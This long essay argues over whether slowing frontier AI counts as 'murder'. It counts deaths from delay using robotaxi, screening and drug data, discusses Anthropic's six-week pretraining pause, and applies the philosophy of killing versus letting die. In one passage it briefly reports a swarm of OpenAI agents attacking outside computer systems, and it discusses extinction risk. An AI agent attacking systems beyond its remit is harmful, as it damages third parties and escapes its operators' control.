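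Independent researchers have found a large advantage too. A July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, covered roughly 50 million Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that the result was weaker in Austin. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. That is a good reason to doubt the exact percentage, but about two-thirds of Waymo's crashes would have to be missing from the data to erase the gap.

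Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor (Enrico, 2026, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*).

None of these figures measures deaths. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so if humans had driven Waymo's 271 million miles, their crashes would have killed about three people. If the cars prevent deaths at the same rate as injuries, they have saved two or three lives in all their driverless miles, which is too few to measure. Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in an earlier RAND study that it would take 275 million driverless miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that the cars were no deadlier than human drivers.

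By the same rough arithmetic, a one-year ban on a fleet that would have driven 100 million miles would cause about 310 more injury crashes and one more death. These figures may be too high, because some robotaxi passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, and because robotaxis drive many miles empty between fares.

The possible gains are far larger. If every car in the United States were as safe as Waymo's seem to be, around 30,000 fewer Americans might die each year. But Americans drive 271 million miles about every 45 minutes, so replacing human drivers would take an enormous number of self-driving cars. Local bans and permit rules restrict these cars in some places. A slowdown in frontier AI would hardly affect them, because they run on specialised software. However, Waymo's researchers have built an experimental driving model on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and a freeze lasting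 many years might slow later improvements.

### Breast screening and a lung drug

Medicine offers stronger evidence, from a randomised trial. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the European standard. In the other, software scored every mammogram for risk, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. In the 2025 results, radiologists working with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the other group, and did 44% fewer readings.

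Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily save lives, since some of the extra ones might never have harmed anyone. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings and are often the dangerous ones. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The difference of 11 cancers between two groups of roughly 53,000 women each could easily be due to chance. The researchers had set out to show that screening with AI was no worse, and they succeeded.

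The trial has not yet produced an estimate of lives saved. The lighter workload may matter more than the extra detection, because a clinic short of radiologists could screen women who now go unscreened. A health service would lose these benefits if it banned the software, but a cap on frontier models wouldn't affect them.

Drugs take longer to reach patients. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that kills about half of patients within three to five years of diagnosis. Its maker, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the drug's biological target and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on a placebo. Insilico announced in September 2026 that the first patient had received a dose in a Phase 3 trial, normally the last stage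 before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

The company says it took about 18 months to go from searching for a target to choosing a molecule, and that this work ended in early 2021. If the drug is approved in 2029 or 2030, the whole process will have taken ten years or more. An AI that did its part instantly would have saved at most a year and a half. The rest of the time is spent checking that the drug is safe, giving it to people and seeing what happens to them. Many patients who have the disease today will die before approval, and training frontier models faster wouldn't change that.

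If a slowdown delays the discovery of a drug by a year, the drug reaches patients a year later, however long the trials take, because the stages come one after another. The delay shrinks only if drugs have to wait for testing. If AI already proposes more good candidates than hospitals and investors have the capacity or money to test, a candidate that arrives a year late would have had to wait anyway, and patients lose little. Better AI might also shorten the trials by finding drugs with larger effects, which researchers can detect in fewer patients. An accelerationist can accept everything about rentosertib's slow progress and still think that delaying frontier AI leads to deaths.

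### Anthropic's six weeks

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a frontier slowdown on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of text and other data.) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his reasons, which were mainly to gain time to protect the model's weights (the files that make up the trained system) from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and Lotz reports that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

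By a crude count of 170,000 deaths a day, a 42-day delay causes 7.1 million deaths, which would make it one of the deadliest decisions in history.

The number is wrong from the first step of the path, because a six-week delay in pretraining holds AI back by less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the run that starts in January will presumably benefit from better methods its researchers develop in December.

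Lifland's estimate is about dangers, and cures might not be delayed by the same amount. If they are, the crude figure falls to between 340,000 and 510,000 deaths. If there is also an even chance that AI could prevent half of all deaths, it falls to between 85,000 and 130,000.

Even that range is uncertain, and it could be too low or too high. The modelled delay comes only from starting pretraining later, but Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing the frontier to projects that include alignment, which could slow the company further (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Customers might also have to wait the full six weeks for the next model. However, they would lose only its improvements over current models, which Rojas notes remain available, and they could switch to a competitor. A LessWrong commenter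 wondered whether there was a real pause, since Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and be using its computers for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

A delay this short also gives the world little extra time for safety work. Safety advocates can't count the deaths from a delay of two or three days and the benefits from one of six weeks. The benefits have to come from what Anthropic does before January. Better security could prevent a theft, and alignment work could make the next model safer, even if powerful AI arrives on almost the same date. Cutting the risk of extinction by about 0.006 percentage points would outweigh 510,000 deaths. Nobody can say whether six weeks of preparation would achieve that, but it is a modest target for anyone who puts the total risk at several percent.

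Amodei is well aware of what AI might do for patients. He began his career as a biologist looking for better treatments, and he gives AI's "great benefits" as one reason why a full pause would be "infeasible and undesirable". In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that not building the technology "deprives humanity of benefits", but also that building it too fast is reckless and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the paragraph that announces the delay, he compares six weeks with the lead that American companies have over one another and over Chinese developers, but doesn't mention people who might die waiting.

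No prominent accelerationist seems to have called the six-week delay lethal, although Andreessen's charge plainly covers it. The loudest early complaints came from people who already feared AI, so it isn't surprising that they didn't count the patients. Lifland thought Amodei's plans did not go far enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Commenters on LessWrong mostly argued about whether Anthropic was sincere. Perhaps accelerationists hadn't noticed the delay, or perhaps few people believe the charge when it is applied to an actual delay.

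### Longer waits and later cures

Other measures would delay AI by more. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The wait applies to each new model, so the delays add up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long both versions would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). The paper attributes the small delay to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

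The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The length of that delay depends on when superintelligence would otherwise arrive. The last row of this table uses 2030 as the assumed date.

| Slowdown | Delay to powerful AI | Crude count of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | 340,000–510,000 |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days | 6.3 million |
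| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days | 21 million |
| No superintelligence until 2040 | 10 years | 620 million |

The first row measures the delay to dangerous capabilities and the others measure the delay to superintelligence, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the death toll for the longest delay is more than a thousand times that for the shortest. Every row counts all deaths as preventable and subtracts nothing for any reduction in risk.

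The charge is a serious one in the last row. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown", and he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible while it seeks an international deal. If superintelligence would quickly end most disease, a great many people would die because of a ten-year wait. Supporters of the wait should say so, and they have to argue that the risk it removes is even larger.

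Accelerationists can add that the distinction between slowing frontier AI and limiting uses of AI disappears over time. Driverless cars and screening software are now separate from frontier models, but future cures may depend on those models. Amodei expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Häggström summarises the central idea of Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as a century of scientific progress compressed into a decade. If a general system produces that progress, delaying the system delays every treatment it would have found, even if medical software is exempt.

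One reply is that specialised medical AI could keep improving under a cap, and that governments could spend more on it. Researchers are also far from exhausting the medical uses of existing models. This would recover some of the loss, but nobody knows how much. The best-documented gains so far have come from specialised systems, but any AI-derived treatment now in late trials came from AI that is several years old, so the record may understate how useful the newest general models are. Supporters of a long frontier slowdown therefore cannot assure patients that they would lose nothing by it.

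### Deaths that AI has caused

A fair count also has to include the people AI has killed. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. American regulators reported in 2024 that foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a system that steers and brakes but needs constant supervision. Several families have sued AI companies over the suicides of relatives who had confided in chatbots. They include the parents of Adam Raine, who died in 2025 at age 16. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Such deaths are much harder to count than deaths in car crashes, and it is just as hard to count the people whom chatbots have persuaded to get help.

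These deaths are few compared with the numbers either camp forecasts, and they aren't the ones safety advocates fear most. Amodei's main example of danger in September was an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He acknowledged that no one was hurt, but he worries about what a more capable swarm could do within 6 to 12 months. So both sides of the debate over a frontier slowdown rely mostly on predictions, either of harm that hasn't happened yet or of cures that nobody has found.

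Accidents can also cause delays. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, then Waymo's main American rival, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived. California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. If Cruise's cars would have become as safe as Waymo's, some people will be injured or killed because the cars never returned to the road.

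## Whether preventing a rescue counts as killing

Even if a slowdown would let millions of people die whom AI would have saved, it wouldn't follow that anyone had murdered them. A government that raises a speed limit can predict roughly how many more people will die on the roads, and hardly anyone calls the transport minister a murderer. To defend the word "murder", Andreessen would have to show that people who delay AI have something in common with murderers that the minister doesn't.

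### What murder requires

Andreessen wrote "a form of murder", so he may not have meant the crime as courts define it. But the word "murder" is forceful because of the crime it names, and the legal definitions are a fair guide to what most people condemn.

Under the Ninth Circuit's *16.1 Murder—First Degree*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, the prosecution must prove that the defendant unlawfully killed a named person with premeditation and "malice aforethought", which means killing either intentionally or "recklessly with extreme disregard for human life". In England and Wales, a murderer must have intended to kill someone or cause them grievous bodily harm, according to *Homicide*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors. Killing someone through gross negligence is manslaughter.

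Intent is the element most obviously missing from a campaign to slow AI. Deaths are neither the campaigners' goal nor their means of reaching it. A poisoner's plan fails if the victim recovers, but the campaigners would be delighted if every patient somehow survived a pause, and their plan would lose nothing.

Good intentions aren't a complete answer, though. The English guidance distinguishes intent from motive, and the prosecution doesn't have to show that the killer wished for the death. Juries may also find intent where a defendant knew that death was virtually certain to follow. An accelerationist could therefore argue that supporters of a ten-year ban know that patients will die waiting and go ahead anyway. But those supporters think there is a serious chance that the AI would kill the same patients along with everyone else. They may be wrong, but a person who takes away a medicine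 because they honestly believe it is probably poison doesn't intend the patient's death.

Recklessness is a closer fit, because a campaigner who demanded a ban without caring how many patients would die as a result would have something like the attitude in the American definition. But campaigners aren't disregarding human life if they have counted those deaths and concluded that the ban would save more people, even if that conclusion is wrong.

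The killing must also be unlawful, but lobbying, voting for a statute and postponing one's own product are legal. Their legality would settle the matter in court but not morally, since governments have lawfully killed a great many people. The harder question is whether someone who delays AI has killed anyone.

### A woman in a river

A woman has fallen into a flooded river and is clinging to a branch that will soon break. A man on the bank has a rope and could safely throw it to her, but he walks on and she drowns. Most people would be appalled that he let her die, but would still say that the river killed her.

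James Rachels argued that letting someone die is in itself no better than killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes his pair of cases from 1975, in which one man drowns his young cousin in the bath and another, who planned to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious underwater and lets him die. Rachels saw no moral difference between the two men. Warren Quinn replied that they may well be equally wicked, but that killing is much harder to justify. A man on a riverbank would be blameless if he left one person to drown because he needed his rope to save two others around the bend, but he couldn't justify pushing a passer-by into the river to save the same two people.

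Quinn's reply is useful because supporters of a slowdown offer a justification for it. A moderately good reason might be enough if delaying AI only lets patients die, but the reason has to be far stronger if the delay kills them.

Now suppose that someone else throws the woman a rope, and a third person cuts it while she is climbing. The river still drowns her, but the person who cut the rope has done something much worse than walk past. Philosophers disagree about how to classify a prevented rescue like this. On Quinn's account, it is doing harm. Philippa Foot, on the usual reading, would have called it "enabling" harm, meaning removing a barrier that would have stopped the harm, and she treated enabling as a way of allowing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports experiments in which Barry, Lindauer and Øverland found that people treat removing a barrier as a category of its own.

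Jeff McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993) argues that removing someone's protection counts as letting them die only if the person removing it also provided it, and only if it either needed more effort from that person or hadn't yet started to work. Suppose a man jumps from a burning building towards a safety net that a firefighter has set up. If the man's enemy takes the net away, the enemy kills him. If the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people, the firefighter only lets him die. By the same test, a rescuer who lets go of a woman's rope to save two others only lets her die, but a stranger who cuts the rope kills her.

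Fiona Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, uses a case without malice to answer the objection that the enemy's malice explains the whole difference. A man needs a net to save his wife from another burning building. He may take his own net, even though somebody else is about to land in it, but he may not take a net that belongs to the person falling. His motive is the same in both cases. Woollard admits that ownership doesn't explain everything, because many people would call it "murder" if he pulled his own net away only to protect its expensive frame from the heat.

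Matthew Hanser puts preventing a rescue in a third category, separate from killing and letting die. He counts it as a way of doing harm, unlike letting die, but thinks it is no worse than letting die unless something else makes it worse, such as taking or blocking resources that don't belong to the person who prevents the rescue. In his view, someone has prevented a rescue only if the victim would otherwise have been saved.

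In American law, a person who intentionally stops someone else from giving necessary aid can be liable for the physical harm that results. An appeals court relied on this rule in *Barnes v. Dungan* (1999). Sharon Barnes had a heart attack in 1996 while working at an animal sanctuary in New York State. Her husband alleged that a colleague trained in resuscitation offered to help, that their supervisor forbade it, and that Barnes would otherwise have lived. The court allowed his lawsuit to go ahead without deciding whether the allegations were true. It distinguished preventing aid from merely failing to help, and said the aid "must have been actually prevented". But the case was a claim for damages, so her husband did not have to prove murder.

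In a third version of the story, an official has forbidden shops to sell any rope that hasn't passed a two-year strength test. Nobody on the bank has a rope, and the woman drowns, although an untested rope in a nearby storeroom would have held. The official has prevented a rescue by law, much as the other person did with a knife, and the ropes didn't belong to the official. But the official has never seen the woman, made the same rule for everyone, and has kept weak ropes from snapping in other people's hands.

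Such rules usually follow disasters. The Mercatus Center's *Why the FDA Prevents Well-Informed Patients From Getting New Drugs* recounts that a drug called Elixir Sulfanilamide fatally poisoned more than 100 Americans in 1937. Congress then required companies to get approval before selling new medicines.

### Flanigan's case against drug regulators

The philosopher Jessica Flanigan thinks that officials who keep untested medicines from patients seriously wrong them. Her argument is much more careful than Andreessen's accusation and is the best support for it.

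Flanigan starts from informed consent. A competent patient may refuse a treatment even if refusing means death, because the patient's body and life are at stake and the patient knows best what risks are worth running. In *Respect Patients' Choices to Self-Medicate* (2017), an essay for the online journal Cato Unbound, she argues that the same reasons support a right to take unapproved drugs. Scientists can measure a drug's side effects, but they can't work out from the measurements whether a dying person should accept those effects. She would let agencies test and certify drugs and publish the results, while leaving patients free to buy uncertified ones.

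Flanigan argues that the rules can violate patients' rights even if they restrict only companies, because officials can violate a right by forbidding other people to supply what someone needs to exercise it. Flanigan compares the rules to a law against providing abortions, which restricts women's rights even if it never threatens a woman with punishment.

Flanigan argues that when a patient dies while a drug awaits approval, the disease looks like the only cause, so the public notices deaths from bad drugs but overlooks deaths from delayed ones. She thinks the deaths from delay are morally worse, because patients can accept the risk of a dangerous drug, but "no one consents to the dangers of drug regulation."

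In her book *Pharmaceutical Freedom*, according to Jonathan Anomaly's review, she goes further and argues that regulators who enforce the approval rules actively kill patients. She recognises that she must then show that the officials violate rights in ways for which they are morally responsible. Anomaly finds the claim hard to demonstrate. He points out that some people die and others live under any set of rules, so officials who enforce building codes and traffic laws would "kill people" in the same sense. If a rule benefits most people most of the time, everyone has a reason to accept it before knowing whom it will hurt.

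That reply works better for traffic laws than for Flanigan's patients. A man with months to live already knows that the rule will hurt him, and taking the drug doesn't endanger anyone else, as running a red light would. Flanigan makes a strong case that the state wrongs a terminally ill adult when it stops him from taking a promising drug he wants to try. That wrong could be grave without being murder, and it is less clear whether the state kills him.

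An American court was less sympathetic in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007). A patients' group appealed to the old legal doctrines of self-defence, necessity and "interference with rescue" (FDA Law Blog, 2007), but the court held that dying patients have no constitutional right to drugs that have passed only initial safety trials, according to LexPlug's summary. The dissent objected that the majority had dwelt on the limits of those doctrines and ignored the reason for them, the special importance of trying to save a life.

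Flanigan mostly discusses drugs that somebody could hand to the patient if the law allowed it. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu considers treatments still in development, which brings the argument closer to AI. In a passage quoted in Cato Unbound's *The Track Record of Right to Try and Why It Matters* (2017), he writes that to delay by a year a cure for a disease that kills 100,000 people annually "is to be responsible for the deaths of those 100,000 people". He doesn't use the word "murder", and responsibility is much broader than murder. A surgeon who takes a reasonable risk is also responsible for the result if the patient dies.

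### From ropes to AI

The river story distinguishes two kinds of slowdown that Andreessen treats as one. When Anthropic postponed its own training run for six weeks, it was like someone withholding their own rope. Nobody had a right to that model by a particular date, and the company stopped no one else from building one, so at worst it let people die rather than killing them. A government that bans frontier training stops other people from making something with their own money and computers. Under McMahan's test, the government has no excuse, because it didn't provide what it is blocking, and Hanser would also count that fact against it. A government ban therefore needs a better justification than a voluntary delay.

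Even a ban differs from cutting the rope, and the differences aren't all equally good excuses.

Nobody has built the AI that would cure the patient, so a ban prevents a barrier to the patient's death from coming into existence, whereas cutting a rope removes one that already exists. This difference matters less than it may seem, because someone who burned down the rope-maker's workshop the night before a flood, knowing that the village had no other rope, would be responsible for the drownings. But the excuse is stronger when the rescue depends on many further steps. Before a training run can lead to a cure, scientists, investors, doctors and regulators must each do something they haven't yet decided to do, and the patient has no claim on most of their work.

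The rescue is also uncertain. That alone doesn't excuse anyone, since a person can kill without making death certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who slips small doses of poison into a victim's meals, with a 20% chance that they won't be fatal. If the victim dies, the poisoner has killed. But a doctor can find the poison afterwards, whereas after a ten-year ban nobody could tell from examining a dead patient whether an AI that never existed would have found the right drug in time. The court in *Barnes* required aid that someone had actually prevented, which couldn't be proved here.

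Not knowing who the victims are is an even weaker excuse. A person who poisons a city's water murders people without knowing their names, and an estimate of deaths can be sound even if it doesn't identify anyone. But as Bostrom noted, the old and the very ill can't wait as long as the young. Supporters of a pause can tell a healthy 25-year-old that it is for her own good, but not an 85-year-old man with heart failure, who may lose his only chance of rescue for other people's sake. He is the hardest case for safety advocates, and the pause is unfair to him even if it saves lives overall.

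The most important difference is that the rescue might kill bystanders. Suppose the rope has caught around the legs of a child on the bank, and the woman's weight is pulling the child into the river. Someone who cuts the rope to save the child prevents the woman's rescue, and she drowns, but it would be perverse to call this murder.

In a similar example from Woollard, a mountain rescuer is driving two badly injured men to hospital when a boulder blocks the road. The only way through in time is to push the boulder down onto Charlie, who is trapped below. Most people think the rescuer may leave Charlie unaided if stopping to help him would mean the two men die, but may not crush him to save them. If pushing the boulder is wrong, a bystander who stops the rescuer from doing it doesn't murder the two men, although they die as a result.

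A developer who launches a system that may kill everyone puts billions of people in Charlie's position, except that they face a risk and he faces certain death. Ambulances slightly endanger pedestrians, but blocking one for that reason would be outrageous. Banning superintelligence resembles blocking the ambulance if the chance that it kills everyone is one in a billion, but it resembles holding back the boulder if the chance is one in five. Philosophical arguments can't establish which estimate is closer to the truth, so much of the dispute about murder depends on how large the risk is.

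Flanigan's own principles support this conclusion. Craig Klugman objected to her essay in *Often, Doctor Knows Best* (2017) that some drugs harm people who don't take them. She accepts restrictions in such cases. Her book defends compulsory vaccination and limits on antibiotics, because antibiotic overuse breeds resistant bacteria that can kill other people. Anomaly illustrates the principle with someone who celebrates New Year's Eve by firing bullets into the air over central London. As in Häggström's objection to the surgery comparison, a patient can accept a risk for himself but not for his neighbours. Flanigan's argument therefore helps Andreessen most where AI endangers only its user, as a program that suggests treatments to a dying volunteer might, and least with frontier AI, which is what safety advocates want to slow.

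### "Harm" or "cost"

Two participants in a LessWrong discussion argued over a nearly identical question. The first, who favours faster AI development, wrote that anyone who blocks a cure for cancer harms him if he then dies of the disease, even if they call his death a forgone benefit. The other replied that the disease is responsible, arguing that a cancer patient can sue the factory whose chemicals caused the tumour, but not a scientist who retired a year short of finding the cure or an agency that rejected the scientist's grant application.

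The accelerationist then described a man who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head. He argued that this harms the patient, and that a government likewise harms patients when it forcibly stops companies from speeding up medicine. His opponent agreed that the gunman harms the patient but denied that the use of force explains why, because a surgeon who walked out halfway through the operation would also harm the patient. The opponent thought that forcing a scientist to retire wrongs the scientist but not the people the scientist might have cured.

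Neither the accelerationist nor their opponent is quite right. Lawsuits are a poor test of responsibility, as the accelerationist pointed out, and under *Barnes* a bereaved family can sue someone who stops a willing rescuer anyway. Force does seem to matter, since a scientist who retires withholds only his own help, while a government that forbids research blocks other people's. But the surgeon has a particular patient and a treatment that works, and the future discoverer of a cure has neither yet. The man who stops the surgeon with a gun is therefore more like someone who cuts a rescuer's rope than like a legislator who votes for a pause.

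The opponent later admitted that he had been careless. He wrote that anyone who dies suffers a harm, and that he had meant only that the regulator doesn't inflict it. He objected to the word "harm" because people demand a stronger justification for doing harm than for failing to prevent it, so using the word implicitly holds regulators to a higher standard. He suggested that accelerationists speak instead of a "cost" in human lives, which he noticed was Bostrom's usual word.

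Such choices of wording can strongly affect what people choose. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, people chose between treatment plans for a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that one plan would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When told instead that 400 people would die under that plan, only 22% chose it. An accelerationist who takes AI arriving on schedule as the baseline sees a pause as a loss of life, while a safety advocate who takes the present world as the baseline sees a launch as the threat and the cures as a gain that can wait.

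The philosopher Frances Kamm has tried to define the starting point by asking what would happen if the agent did not intervene. This test partly supports each side. The regulator has to answer for the deaths from delay, since the AI would arrive sooner without regulation, but the developer also has to answer for the danger of a system that would not otherwise exist.

Whether people consider something killing may also depend on whether they already condemn it. In experiments by Cushman and colleagues, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia, moral disapproval affected whether people classed behaviour as doing harm or allowing it. Someone who thinks a pause is foolish and cowardly may therefore sincerely regard what its supporters consider a precaution as killing. In that case, calling the pause murder expresses disapproval without giving a reason for it.

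The accelerationist in the exchange conceded that his case depends largely on the risk from AI being low. But he rejected the argument from future people at any level of risk, because he found it monstrous to treat billions of real people as a rounding error. Bostrom's calculations for people now alive show that someone can share that reaction and still support a pause.

### Applying the standard to everyone

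If causing death by delay is murder, whatever the motive and however uncertain the chain of events, it would be strange if causing death by haste were not. On the crudest count, a launch with a 1% chance of killing everyone causes more expected deaths than a year's delay, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance causes more than a six-week delay. By that standard, any developer who accepted such a risk would be a murderer on a larger scale than the people Andreessen accuses.

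Launching a dangerous AI is also closer to an ordinary killing than imposing a pause is. Foot distinguished between starting a harmful sequence of events and letting one continue. Cancer and old age are already under way when a government imposes a pause, but developers would have started a runaway AI themselves. This would be true even if a rival was about to launch an equally dangerous system. In an example by Frances Howard-Snyder, an assassin shoots a man whom a second assassin would have shot anyway, and the first assassin has plainly killed him. A rival can make a difference in the case of delay, because the patient lives if another company produces the cure on time.

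None of this makes AI developers murderers in the ordinary sense, since they, like safety advocates, don't intend to kill anyone. Stop AI's phrase "attempted murder" is even further from the law, because in England that crime requires an intent to kill. The relevant fault would again be recklessness, which would depend on what developers believed about the risk and what they did to reduce it.

If preventing a rescue counts as killing, many respectable institutions would also be guilty. A drug company can use its patent to stop a competitor from selling a cheap copy to people who can't afford the original. This is a clearer case of prevented rescue than a pause in AI, because the drug already exists and works, doctors could name the patients, and the company asks the courts to block the sale. By the same standard, if Insilico's drug for lung scarring works, everyone who insists on finishing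 its trial is helping to kill the patients who die before the trial ends.

An investor who backs a video game instead of a cancer drug delays the drug, but people don't ordinarily call this murder. *Killing and letting die* (2001), an encyclopedia entry, observes that people who fail to give to famine relief may feel somewhat guilty but don't consider themselves murderers.

An accelerationist can reply that the investor only withholds his own money, while a regulator uses force, and that delay is murder only when it is forced. That distinction is reasonable. But it means that Anthropic and every other company that slows down voluntarily is not committing murder, so Andreessen would have to give up his claim about "any deceleration". The patents and the trial rules would still count as murder.

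Some people would accept that result. Flanigan does for most of the approval rules, and a thorough libertarian might say the same of patents. Most people would instead argue that these practices save more people than they kill, because patents pay for research that finds more drugs and trials keep dangerous or useless ones off the market. Safety advocates defend a pause the same way, and anyone who accepts this defence for patents can't reject it for AI just by calling a pause "murder".

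A more radical accelerationist might dismiss all these distinctions as hair-splitting while people die. McMahan shares some of this impatience in a passage reproduced on a page of quotations titled *doing and allowing*. He finds it hard to believe that how someone brings about an outcome could matter more than the outcome itself, when the outcome is the loss of an entire human life. If he is right, the difference between a regulator and a poisoner may be smaller than it feels. The same would be true of a developer, and we could judge developers and regulators only by how many people live and die.

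### What people who delay AI still owe

People who reject the word "murder" still have a duty to count the deaths. If safety advocates defend a pause by arguing that it saves more people than it loses, they need at least a rough estimate of both numbers. Advocates who won't discuss the patients at all give up their best answer to the charge of recklessness.

Those who stop research by force have a heavier duty to prevent the deaths that result. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland argue that people must give up more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it. If they are right, a legislature that bans other people's research should accept considerable expense to prevent deaths from the ban. It could exempt medical systems that pose no wider danger or pay for research that the ban interrupts. It should also lift the ban once the risk no longer justifies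 it, just as a firefighter who takes a net away from a falling man because other people need it has no excuse for withholding it once they are safe.

A developer that wants to launch a system with some chance of killing people who never agreed to the risk has a matching duty to say how large it thinks the risk is, what it has done to reduce it, and why the benefits can't wait until the risk is lower.

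## How the charge compares with doom rhetoric

Both camps include people who predict deaths and people who have accused their opponents of murder. Andreessen makes the prediction and the accusation in consecutive sentences. Among safety advocates, the two tend to come from different people, which critics of doom rhetoric often overlook.

The best-known prediction of doom is the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The accusation of attempted murder comes from Stop AI, a small protest group in San Francisco. In November 2025, when members of the group were facing trial for blocking the doors of OpenAI's headquarters, their public defender's investigators served Altman with a subpoena on stage. In a statement on X, reported in The Daily Beast's *Billionaire AI Overlord Sam Altman Ambushed Onstage*, the group described its "non-violent actions" as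 an attempt to slow OpenAI "in their attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth".

On Garry's List, the technology investor Garry Tan quotes this phrase without the word "non-violent" and calls it the language "this movement uses". He says a 20-year-old read it and concluded that murdering Altman would be self-defence, but he gives no evidence that the man arrested for the April attack ever saw it. Stop AI is also a poor representative of the whole movement. When it held a press conference about the trial in 2026, the only news outlet to attend was Gazetteer SF, which published *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

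Andreessen's critics have also restated his claim in stronger terms. Salon (2024) took him to mean that anyone who advocates slowing research on advanced AI is "no better than a murderer". He doesn't name any such person, but the conclusion follows easily from his sentence.

| Feature | Andreessen: delay is "a form of murder" | Yudkowsky and Soares: "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" | Stop AI: OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone" |
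|---|---|---|---|
| Number of deaths | Not stated; at most about 62 million a year | About 8.2 billion | About 8.2 billion, and all other life |
| Certainty | Certain | Certain if anyone builds superintelligence | Not stated; an attempt can fail |
| Deadline | None; people die every day | None in the title | None in the statement |
| Reversibility | The delay can end, but the dead stay dead | Irreversible | Irreversible |
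| Victims | Unnamed patients and accident victims | Everyone, including the reader | Everyone, including the reader |
| Culprits | Unnamed people who slow AI | "Anyone" who builds it | OpenAI |
| Blame | Moral | Causal | Moral |
| Violent imagery | Technology as a "violent assault" on the unknown | None in the title | AI companies holding a gun to people's heads |
| Could violence seem to help? | Yes, to someone who thinks a few opponents are holding AI back | Only to someone who ignores the word "anyone" | Yes, to someone who thinks OpenAI is the main danger |
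| Speaker's power | A billionaire investor with access to politicians | Two researchers at a nonprofit | A small protest group |

Andreessen resembles Stop AI more than Yudkowsky and Soares do in how he assigns blame. Comparing his accusation with the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, or Stop AI's accusation with his milder sentence about AI saving lives, sets one side's worst wording against the other side's best.

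### Scale, certainty and time

Extinction would kill as many people as now die in about 132 years. Even if AI could prevent every death, as an accelerationist might believe, a delay would have to last that long to kill as many people. But larger numbers don't always make people angrier. A man who thinks AI could have cured his dying wife may care more about her death than about 8 billion hypothetical ones.

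Andreessen's claim is worded with as much certainty as the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though the title predicts deaths only if someone builds the machine. Mowshowitz thinks people may make such a statement without qualification if they believe it and consider it very likely, for example more than 90% likely. Under that rule, an advocate who puts the risk at 20% shouldn't repeat the title as a personal forecast. Andreessen could say that "any deceleration" will lead to deaths only if he were very confident that even a two-week delay at one company would do so, and he gives no reason for such confidence.

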